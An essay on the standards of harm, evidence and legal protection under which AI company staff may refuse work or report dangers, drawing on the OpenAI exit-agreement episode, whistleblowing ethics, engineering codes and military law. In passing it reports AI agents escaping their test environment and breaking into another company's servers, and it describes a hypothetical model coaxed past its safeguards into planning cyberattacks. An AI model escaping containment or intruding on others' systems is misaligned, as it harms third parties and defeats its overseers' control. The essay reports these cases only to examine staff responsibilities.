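# When AI company staff should refuse work or report it: standards of harm, proof and legal protection

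## What can an employee who thinks the work is dangerous do?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the engineers and researchers who build and test these models come to think that a task, product or company practice is dangerous, and a few think the whole enterprise is. They can refuse an assigned task while remaining employees. They can also turn to whistleblowing, in which an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. Employers may respond to either with retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing the employee for doing so. A report for which the law forbids retaliation is called a protected disclosure.

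In the standard case, a whistleblower notices that their employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from that case and then adds others, in which the whistleblower is a contractor, the danger breaks no law, or the report goes to a journalist or stays within the company. AI staff mostly face these other cases, where it is much less clear how serious and how certain the harm has to be.

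### From a conversation to a resignation

The easiest response is to raise the concern with a manager. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo later told the New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald republished, that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed.

Using an internal channel, such as a hotline or a line to the board, is a little riskier for the employee. It creates a record, and unless the channel is truly anonymous, the company also learns who is worried. OpenAI has run an anonymous "Integrity Line" since about April 2024, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

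Unlike a complaint, a refusal to do a task forces the manager to drop the work, give it to somebody else or discipline the employee.

Once an employee reports a concern to a government, the company no longer controls how it is handled. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that the company's secrecy agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. Telling the public is a further step, and employees who take it usually have less legal protection.

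Finally, the employee can resign, which ends the salary and forfeits any unvested shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

This order is rough. A quiet resignation with another job waiting may be less risky for the employee than a public accusation. People also combine the steps, as Coxon did when he announced his departure in a post that drew more than 115 million views. On its own, resigning warns nobody and cuts the employee off from further evidence.

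### The three parts of a threshold

A threshold is how severe the harm and how strong the evidence must be before a given response by an employee is justified or legally protected. The response is easy to leave out, but arguments over whether a worry is "serious enough" tend to stay unresolved unless people specify which response they mean.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own safety tests find that its new model, after some coaxing past its safeguards, will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators think the attacks would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its staff believe outsiders can easily get around, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public.

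The harm is serious by any ordinary standard, though the damage falls far short of the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, California's AI law. The evaluators have test results for what the model can do, but whether outsiders will defeat the protections is a judgement, and a competent colleague might judge differently. Anyone could compare the results with the public statement to settle whether the company misdescribed its tests. Manifest harm is harm, or illegality, that would be obvious to any reasonable person in the employee's position without further inquiry. The cyberattacks are probable harm, which is harm that the evidence makes likely but that informed people could still dispute.

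On these facts, objecting to a manager needs no defence, because if the employee is wrong, the company has lost only an hour. A confidential report to a government agency also looks justified, and Bullock and Arnold think it is common sense that the company should not be able to fire someone for making one. Publishing the technique that gets past the safeguards would be hard to defend on the same facts, because it would show attackers how to do it.

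A usable threshold probably has to test the quality of the evidence separately from the employee's own confidence. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. If the threshold were only the size of the harm times its probability, anyone who held that figure and multiplied it by the world's population could justify almost any response, including some that a colleague with a lower figure would call reckless.

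### What the employer can hold over the employee

Most American employees work "at will", which means either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for none. An engineer who objects to a product launch is therefore protected only if an exception applies. As LawAI explains, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, although some cover particular industries, such as railways and food. State statutes fill part of the gap. Courts typically also bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy", which may include firing someone for a warning about public safety. But so much depends on the court and the facts that even an employee with a lawyer often can't predict the outcome.

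Contracts may also limit what an employee can say. A confidentiality or nondisclosure agreement forbids the employee to pass on company information. Technology firms use these agreements widely and have a reasonable motive, because a rival could otherwise acquire a company's methods by hiring its staff. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when the criticism is based entirely on public facts. Courts sometimes decline to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would protect them.

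Trade-secret law applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee who thinks the work is dangerous but legal.

Money matters at least as much. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units, which "vest" (become the employee's own) after a set period. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 people, about six times the inflation-adjusted figure at Google before it went public, according to Fortune (2026). Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, holds about $700,000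 of them and cannot legally sell until the company has gone public and a further waiting period has passed. "So I'm just stuck," he said (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). Ho was complaining about OpenAI's valuation, not its safety, and he did so in public, so owning the shares had not kept him quiet. Still, somebody whose savings are largely in a former employer's stock has an obvious reason not to discuss that employer's failings. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had used contracts to tie former employees' equity to their silence about the company.

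### The OpenAI exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The company asked him to sign its standard exit paperwork, which included a non-disparagement clause. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), Kokotajlo recalled that the documents and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign.

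Employers often offer departing workers extra money for a promise of silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that its staff had already earned. For Kokotajlo that meant about $1.7 million by his own estimate, nearly $2 million by others, and something like 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he told OpenAI that he would not sign because he thought the policy unethical. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he had no particular revelation in mind. Refusing left him only partly free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

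On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. She wrote, in a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, that the agreement forbade criticism of OpenAI for life and that even acknowledging it existed was a violation. That secrecy explains why so little had become public. AIWI reports that OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

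Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within days Vox obtained company documents that contained the equity threat and had been signed by Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and to release people from existing promises of silence, except where the promise was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo did not lose the money he had risked. Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. It began removing them that June and said it would not enforce the old ones.

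Bad publicity, rather than a court or regulator, made OpenAI back down. A year later, Bullock and Arnold pointed out that the company's promise had not changed the law, so another AI company could have written the same clause. Gantt notes in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that SB 53 has since closed part of that gap for some safety staff in California.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Three of the field's most prominent scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

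1. to make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish critics through their vested pay;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may take concerns to those bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
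4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They attached a condition to the last request. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company already had ways to raise concerns, including the hotline. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected more sharply. He agreed with the spirit of the letter but argued that disclosing a lab's confidential information can be "outright dangerous", and that the fourth request would let safety staff disclose it whenever they thought they should. He would have accepted a right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. He said AI researchers had always been free to voice worries in public as long as they kept secrets. Mowshowitz, who broadly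 supported the signatories, also thought the fourth request was "asking a lot".

Achiam identified a real gap in the fourth request, which requires that other processes have failed but sets no minimum for the severity of the harm or the strength of the evidence. A "risk-related" concern could be almost anything, and the letter's list of risks runs from entrenched inequality to human extinction. But his alternative also leaves a gap, because it protects people with opinions about AI risk but not an evaluator whose evidence is an unpublished test result.

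### Why AI is a hard case

Much of the conduct that AI staff fear is legal. In Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example, a prosecutor might find a broad statute to use after a disaster, but it is highly uncertain whether the release broke any law, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep an employee quiet. The signatories of the 2024 letter likewise complained that ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal activity, when governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

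The harm is also often in the future. When Coxon left Anthropic, he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. It is hard to say what evidence would prove or refute that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that experts disagree on how probable the severe risks are. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that where a statute protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger", this disagreement may make the danger difficult to prove.

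Yet a forecast can quickly come true. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and told a government body beforehand.

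Any proof of danger is inside the company. Often only the people who built a model can identify its risks, and for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. An employee who takes test logs to support a warning may be breaking a contract, but without the logs, outsiders have only the employee's word. Even sharing information with outside evaluators can lead to a dispute over what was permitted, as it did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, an account the researchers reject, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

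## When is reporting a danger morally allowed, and when is it a duty?

People cannot fairly blame an employee for reporting a danger if doing so is permissible, and they can fairly blame the employee for keeping quiet if reporting is a duty. Reporting can be permissible without being a duty. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that some whistleblowers lose their jobs and some go to prison, and asks whether whistleblowing is better seen as supererogatory, meaning good but more than morality demands.

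Many business ethicists think reporting a danger needs a justification because employees owe their firm some loyalty, which a serious enough harm can outweigh. Others reply that a job is only an exchange of money for labour and creates no duty of loyalty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. Even if they are right, an AI engineer still needs a justification, because engineers have usually promised confidentiality and a false accusation would hurt their colleagues.

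### De George's five conditions

The best-known account comes from Richard De George, an American business ethicist who wrote about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. De George offered a "rule of thumb" for workers in large corporations, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. Engineers may go public about the safety of a product if three things are true:

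1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. Their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty only if two more things are true:

4. The engineer has documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company is wrong.
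5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a fuller wording that is less demanding. Employees need to take only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and to themselves, and disclosure need only be likely to prevent the harm without unreasonable drawbacks.

The requirement for documents appears only in the second list. Taken literally, De George's first three conditions let an engineer with no documents go public, provided that the product really will do serious harm. But an engineer in the middle of a dispute doesn't yet know whether it will. The obvious fix is to let people act on a well-grounded belief that the harm is coming, but the three conditions don't settle how well grounded that belief has to be.

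### An engineer and a badly run test

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in nine days and has tested whether it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Dana, an engineer there, reads the logs. The testers used a version of the model that refused most of the questions, and they asked each question only once. The score was far below the company's limit. Dana thinks the score was low because of the refusals, not because the model lacked the ability, and that anyone who got around the refusals would learn much more. The testers reply that more thorough testing made little difference with the previous model.

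Dana has good evidence that the test was weak, and a competent outsider could confirm this from the logs. She has much poorer evidence that the model is dangerous, because a weak test doesn't show whether it is.

The harm she fears is serious, but she can't say that the product will cause it, only that nobody has ruled it out, so De George's first condition is in doubt. She can meet the second by talking to her manager this afternoon. The third is difficult to meet in nine days if the board meets quarterly, though the looser wording would let her skip steps that could not finish in time. Her documents would satisfy the fourth if she claims that the test was inadequate, but not if she claims that the release will hurt people. Publicity might embarrass the company into running the test again, but that possibility falls well short of the strong evidence the fifth condition requires.

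Dana therefore has no duty to go public, and she may not even be permitted to. She has a much better case for demanding a new test and, if her managers refuse, for taking the logs to a regulator in confidence. De George's conditions apply to telling the public. A confidential report should have to meet a lower standard, because an official can examine the logs without publishing them and a mistaken report does less damage.

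If the company repeated the test properly, got a score above its limit and released the model anyway, Dana would have a far stronger case for reporting. The fifth condition would then depend partly on how the company distributes the model, because it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### Davis's rival theory

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argues that De George's approach, the standard theory, conflicts with what we know about real whistleblowers. He raises three objections.

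The first problem is the burden on the whistleblower. The standard theory treats whistleblowers much like passers-by who can rescue a stranger, and we don't normally expect passers-by to ruin themselves. Yet whistleblowers often suffer heavy losses. Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator, and fighting the company's lawyers cost his family hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If losses like these cancel the duty to report, hardly anyone has that duty.

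Davis also argues that whistleblowers sometimes have no harm left to prevent. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified to a presidential commission after the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew. His testimony could no longer prevent that harm, but people treat it as a classic case of whistleblowing.

The third objection is that whistleblowers usually fail. If the duty requires strong evidence of success, then it almost never applies.

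Defenders of De George reply that these objections rest on misreadings. They seem right about the objection concerning failure, because the fifth condition limits only the duty to report, so a whistleblower who expects to fail is still allowed to speak. Boisjoly's testimony could also have protected later crews. The objection about burden is harder to answer, although De George could accept that the duty is rare.

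Davis's own theory is that the duty to report comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. On this view, employees must reveal what they have learned through their work if they believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

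Davis's theory changes what Dana has to prove. If her managers believe the test was sound, they may be mistaken without doing anything seriously wrong. But if they know it was weak and tell the public it was thorough, they are deceiving people, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. She could show this by comparing the logs and the managers' messages with the announcement. This is an advantage for AI staff, because it is often easier to establish what a company did than what its model will do. But Dana could still be wrong about her managers, and if she is, she never had a duty to report, however careful she was.

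The two theories differ most over people who would build the harmful thing themselves. De George's conditions apply equally to the engineer who ran the test and a recruiter who came across the logs by accident. On Davis's theory, an engineer whose report helps clear the model for release contributes to the wrong, while the recruiter probably doesn't. The difference matters when a manager says that somebody else will do the job anyway. That is a serious objection if the only purpose of refusing is to prevent harm, since refusing may change nothing, but it is nearly irrelevant if the purpose is to avoid taking part in a wrong.

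Davis's theory also seems too narrow. A recruiter who finds proof of a coming disaster surely has some duty to tell someone. And because the theory covers only current insiders, it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this counterintuitive. The theory would also exclude Kokotajlo's public criticism of OpenAI after he resigned.

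Avoiding complicity seems to be a better reason to refuse work than to report it. Dana can stop contributing by declining to sign the test report, without telling anyone outside the company. To justify breaking a confidence, she needs to identify someone the disclosure would protect.

### Bok on loyalty, accuracy and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok was more interested in what whistleblowers owe the people they expose. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (Bok, 1980) treats whistleblowing as a choice between public and private goods, and identifies three elements in it: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation.

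Whistleblowers claim to know better than their organisation what the public needs, so they have to get their facts right. Because they are also being disloyal to colleagues, they should normally raise the problem internally first and go public only as a last resort. They are accusing particular people, so fairness requires them to ask whether they are accusing the right ones and whether they are acting out of a grudge or hope of gain.

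Bok also held that the danger should be present or imminent, because risks far in the future lack urgency and it is hard to hold anyone in particular responsible for them. This requirement would rule out many of AI staff's concerns, including Coxon's fear about where competition would lead Anthropic. It is a sensible limit on accusing people, but too strict for deciding what people may say in public.

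When the evidence is in dispute, Bok's advice is probably more practical than De George's or Davis's. Dana should show her criticism to the testers before she takes it further, and ask someone competent outside the team whether it is sound. She should say that the test could not have detected the ability, not that the company is about to release a weapon.

Bok's requirements are mostly about whistleblowing, so they offer less guidance to someone deciding whether to refuse work. They do suggest that refusing should be easier to justify, because an engineer who tells a manager "I won't do this" is dissenting but doesn't publicly accuse anyone or reveal secrets.

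### What the professional codes require

Professional societies have tried to turn these ideas into rules. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States has the most definite rule for engineers whose judgement is overruled. If life or property is in danger, they must notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". If the employer insists on plans that do not meet applicable engineering standards, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Both duties apply even if the engineer is unlikely to succeed.

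One section of the same code forbids engineers to disclose an employer's confidential technical information without consent, with no exception for safety. Another section allows disclosures that the law or the code requires. NSPE's ethics board has resolved at least part of the conflict by reading the second section together with the engineer's primary obligation to protect the public.

The code of ethics of IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers, is vaguer. Members promise to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, but the code doesn't specify whom they should tell, what to do when a manager overrules them or whether they should stop work. They also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations of the code, which in principle binds any manager who is a member.

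The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, addresses AI more directly. Its code of ethics (ACM, 2018) obliges members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", a very low threshold. If leaders fail to act, whistleblowing "may be necessary", though ACM warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Members may disclose confidential information only when it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, and then only to appropriate authorities.

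ACM also makes a member's own ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment, and sets no minimum severity of harm. On machine learning, it says developers who can't reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Dana could cite that rule in asking for a new test, but the rule doesn't specify how good the test has to be.

### The engineers in case 65-12

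In the 1960s, NSPE's ethics board considered a dispute much like Dana's. Company A had designed factory machinery and hired Company B to build it. Company B's engineers believed they had found miscalculations and concluded that the machines could endanger the lives of people nearby. They told their employer, who told Company A. Company A answered that its own engineers considered the design safe, and Company B's managers ordered their staff to go ahead.

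The code at the time forbade engineers to "complete, sign, or seal" unsafe plans. Nobody had asked Company B's engineers to do any of those things, so a literal reading would have allowed them to build the machines. The board thought this reading too narrow, because it believed the rule was meant to keep engineers from taking any part in work that endangers the public.

NSPE's board treated the dispute as an honest difference of opinion and did not try to decide whose calculations were right. It recommended that the engineers propose sending the dispute to impartial experts, such as a technical society in the field. It also said the engineers should refuse to take part until they were satisfied that the machines were safe, even if they lost their jobs as a result.

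So the board did not require the engineers to prove the danger before refusing. They needed to have made an honest professional judgement that lives were at risk, told their employer, and been willing to have impartial experts examine that judgement. A refusal doesn't stop the company from finding someone else, so even if a stubborn engineer holds out forever, a mistaken refusal usually does the public much less harm than a mistaken disclosure might. It is harder to identify impartial experts in Dana's case, since many of the people who understand such tests work for her employer or its competitors.

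NSPE's board was much less demanding when safety was not at stake. In a later case, an engineer at a defence contractor kept protesting about a subcontractor's costly and deficient work until management put the engineer on probation. The board found an "ethical right" to keep protesting as a matter of conscience, but no duty to do so. It also described the engineers in Case 65-12 as "ethically justified" in refusing, which is weaker than the original ruling that they should refuse.

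Safety objections were still mandatory. In another case, an engineer thought it potentially dangerous to run a project without a full-time representative on site, but went along with the client anyway. NSPE's board concluded that the engineer should have insisted on a representative or stopped work. The board has acknowledged that there is "no black and white standard" for how far engineers must go after a warning has failed.

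NSPE has since rewritten the rule behind 65-12. The old version referred to designs "safe to the public health and welfare", while the new one refers only to applicable engineering standards. This could matter for AI, which has few settled standards for a test like the one Dana is worried about. She could still rely on the rule about overruled judgement, but that rule requires engineers to notify someone and doesn't mention withdrawing.

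### What the codes are worth without a licence

American states license engineers, and many construction projects can't legally proceed without a licensed engineer's seal on the plans. An engineer can hold up the work by withholding the seal, and may lose their licence for sealing dangerous plans. AI developers don't need a licence or a seal. If Dana refuses to sign the test report, her manager can ask someone else, who wouldn't risk losing a licence by signing it.

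The societies also have little power to enforce their codes. ACM's complaints procedure covers only its own members, and losing ACM membership is a small penalty compared with losing a job at an AI company. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some people under the previous code, but "it didn't happen a lot", according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018).

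*Risky Rescues and the Duty to Blow the Whistle* argues that a moral duty to prevent harm by whistleblowing may be defensible, but that making it a legal duty for everyone isn't feasible.

The lack of a licence doesn't remove the moral duty. Some philosophers argue that engineers have no special obligation to protect the public, only the one that any employee with the same knowledge and position would have. If so, an unlicensed AI researcher has that obligation too. The researcher can still cite the codes to a manager as evidence that professional bodies regard refusing dangerous work as part of doing the job properly. Whether the law would protect the researcher's job depends heavily on where they work.

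## Should staff wait for obvious harm, or is probable harm enough?

Dana, the engineer with the badly run test, can show that the test was weak but not that the model is dangerous. If staff may act only on obvious harm, she has to keep working and say nothing. If probable harm is enough, she can act now, but so can colleagues who have much weaker evidence for their fears.

The most developed argument for waiting until harm is obvious comes from military law, where judges have spent about a century deciding when a soldier must disobey. People who expect AI disasters to give little warning, such as the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, argue for acting earlier. The judges wrote about soldiers and Saunders mostly about what companies may do, so both arguments need some adjustment before they apply to engineers.

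### The black flag

In 1956, Israel put its Arab villages under curfew. Half an hour after the announcement, people from the village of Kafr Qasim were walking home from their fields, unaware of the curfew. Israeli forces had orders to shoot, and they killed 49 residents, including women and children (Al-Monitor, 2016).

Israeli law excused people who obeyed an order they were legally bound to obey, unless the order was "manifestly unlawful". The trial court, led by Judge Benjamin Halevy, wrote that the mark of such an order "should fly like a black flag above the given order". The illegality had to be certain and obvious from the order itself to anyone with eyes and a conscience, not only to a lawyer. According to *Black flag at a crossroads*, a study of the case, the trial established the doctrine in Israeli military law. A few years later, the judges who convicted the Nazi official Adolf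 Eichmann of organising the deportation of Jews to their deaths quoted the passage in *Attorney General v. Eichmann* and found that his orders had been manifestly illegal.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule. Under article 33, people who commit a war crime on orders can escape responsibility only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so nobody can use the defence for those crimes, as the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) explains. The court has hardly used the article. Its first discussion of the defence took up three pages of an 822-page judgment, according to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

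These rules determine whom to punish for obeying an order, but leave open who may refuse one. Some orders are unlawful without being obviously so, and courts will often excuse a soldier who obeys one. Refusing one is risky, because American military courts presume orders to be lawful and leave it to the soldier who disobeyed to prove otherwise, as the legal scholar Martha Minow notes in *Living Up to Rules* (2007). So in the army, refusal becomes compulsory when an order is manifestly unlawful. Anyone who says AI staff should keep working until the harm is manifest is using that test to decide when refusal becomes *permissible*, which is much harsher.

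### Why armies set the bar so high

One reason to let soldiers disobey only flagrantly criminal orders is that commanders then know which orders their troops will carry out, and soldiers know when they risk prison for obeying.

To maintain discipline, armies train soldiers to follow even trivial commands without argument, and Minow points out that this training is hard to combine with an instruction to question orders. The American Constitution Society (2018) adds that if more soldiers could disobey, senior leaders would have less incentive to decide carefully.

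The last reason is fairness to people who have only part of the information. After the First World War, a German court tried members of a submarine crew for machine-gunning survivors of a hospital ship, the Llandovery Castle. It held that subordinates can normally assume an order is legal, but not an order to shoot survivors. After the Second World War, an American tribunal ruled that a commander was not criminally responsible for "a mere error in judgment as to disputable legal questions". War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* traces this principle through to current American military policy. In Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, a former military lawyer who approved strikes in Iraq says individual soldiers don't know enough to check the legality of every order they receive.

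Discipline is the weakest of these reasons at an AI company. Engineers don't work under fire, and a product launch can usually wait a day while somebody answers a question. Engineers can also resign, unlike soldiers in the field. In *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*, the Israeli columnist Yaron London argues that office workers who miss the black flag deserve harsher punishment than soldiers, because they have plenty of time to think in air-conditioned rooms.

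In military law, a soldier's partial knowledge is a reason not to punish the soldier for trusting an order. Dana's knowledge is also partial, but here fairness means not accusing the testers, who may have run a better test that she hasn't seen. The company can fix that in an afternoon by showing her the results. If it refuses, it has little ground to object when she acts without having seen them.

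Of the arguments for the military standard, predictability applies best to AI companies. A launch may depend on hundreds of people, and a company couldn't plan if each of them could stop work over an ordinary disagreement. Some instructions at an AI company would be manifestly wrong, such as an instruction to report a score that nobody obtained or to destroy test logs that a regulator has demanded. Nearly all of these would involve deceiving someone. A manifest standard would therefore cover fraud fairly well and danger very badly, particularly since the military version concerns illegality and much of what worries AI staff is legal.

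The rule is hard to apply even for soldiers. Orders that are unlawful on their face are rare, and the legality of most problematic orders is unclear, according to Lawfare. In *Obeying Orders*, Osiel (1998) argues that irregular procedure, moral gravity and a clear legal prohibition make illegality manifest, but that these three signs often conflict and go out of date as methods of warfare change. Official paperwork can also hide illegality. Ghiotto (2025) imagines an American president who orders the military to kill a political rival and attaches a legal justification, which makes the order look lawful to the people who receive it. A long safety report could similarly make a reckless release look acceptable to an AI company's staff.

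People also judge whether something is wrong by how others react. Minow quotes a guard at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees. He saw things he found morally questionable but did not report them because he assumed that if anything were out of the ordinary, "someone would have said something". Minow doubts that any version of the rule changes soldiers' behavior much, but she would keep it as a statement of individual responsibility.

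### Disasters that are not obvious beforehand

The problem Osiel raises about changing methods is bigger for AI than for armies. People usually find a danger obvious because they have seen something like it before. Nobody has seen an epidemic that a novice started with a chatbot's help, so the danger of the first one may not be obvious to anybody until people are ill.

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he considers Trinity, the first nuclear test. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, but their calculations suggested it would not. Saunders could have accepted the test if the evidence that it was safe had been overwhelming, but would have opposed it if that evidence had been much weaker. He thinks a 1 in 1,000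 chance of doom would probably have been too high. According to a correction posted beneath the essay, the real calculations were good but did not put the matter beyond reasonable doubt, and Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking them on the day of the test.

Someone who waited for obvious harm would have let the test go ahead with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or even a 1 in 10 chance. Saunders says that when a failure can't be undone, he fears the consequences of building and releasing the technology more than the consequences of holding back.

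Saunders also puts the burden of proof on the company, arguing that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. He ranks mathematical proof as the best evidence a company could offer, but thinks it is out of reach for AI. Next is a safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, followed by extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous abilities. An argument that no independent person has examined ranks near the bottom, and "vibes" rank last. When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptable for developers to patch only the dangerous behaviour they have seen, because they can't know how many similar problems remain.

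Saunders's principle puts Dana in a much stronger position, because it requires the company to show that the model is safe, and her logs are good evidence that the company hasn't done so. Under a manifest standard, she would have to show that the model is dangerous, which she can't do.

This doesn't mean she may leak the logs on a 1 in 1,000 suspicion. Saunders's principle applies to anyone who imposes risks on other people, and a leak can do that too. An employee who speaks up may also prevent nothing, while a company that calls off a dangerous test certainly prevents the danger from that test. Saunders suggests that people who can no longer uphold their principles inside a company should leave by default, as he did. But he supported SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, partly because it would have protected staff who reported critical risks before any harm had occurred, even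 if nobody had broken a law.

### How probable is probable enough?

"Probable harm" covers everything from a slight worry to near certainty. Simple decision theory can narrow it down.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if it is real, and *C* the cost of acting if it turns out to be a false alarm, such as a pointless delay or damage to a colleague's reputation. Acting then has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worth acting when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than

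*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The break-even probability is the chance of harm above which acting does more good than damage on average. Suppose that preventing the harm does 100 units of good, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of damage if it is an internal report, 10 if it is a refusal and 100 if it is a public disclosure. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios affect the result. An internal report is then worth making if the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent, for a refusal and 100/200, or 50 per cent, for a public disclosure.

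This calculation assumes that the response always works. If it has only a chance *q* of preventing the harm, the expected benefit falls to *qB* and the break-even probability rises to *C* / (*C* + *qB*).

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Break-even if it always works | If it works half the time | If it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | 1 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Refusal | 10 | 9% | 17% | 50% |
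| Public disclosure | 100 | 50% | 67% | 91% |

An internal report is worth making even when it will probably fail, because staff lose little by trying. Saunders describes one that succeeded. An early draft of OpenAI's "preparedness framework", its scheme for grading dangerous abilities, did not specify whether the company would release a model it had graded as a critical risk. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it first reduced the risk.

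The evidence needed for a refusal depends more on its chance of success. If a colleague will do the work tomorrow, a refusal may belong in the last column, where it needs evidence as strong as that required for a public disclosure that is sure to work. But a mistaken refusal would then do less damage, because the work would hardly slow, so the true threshold is probably below 50 per cent. On Michael Davis's theory, if an engineer refuses in order to avoid complicity, the refusal doesn't have to prevent anything.

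Under the formula, Saunders's break-even probability of 1 in 1,000 means that *B* is 999 times *C*, so the disaster would be about a thousand times as bad as a needless cancellation. If the disaster is the end of life on Earth, a thousand times is a cautious estimate.

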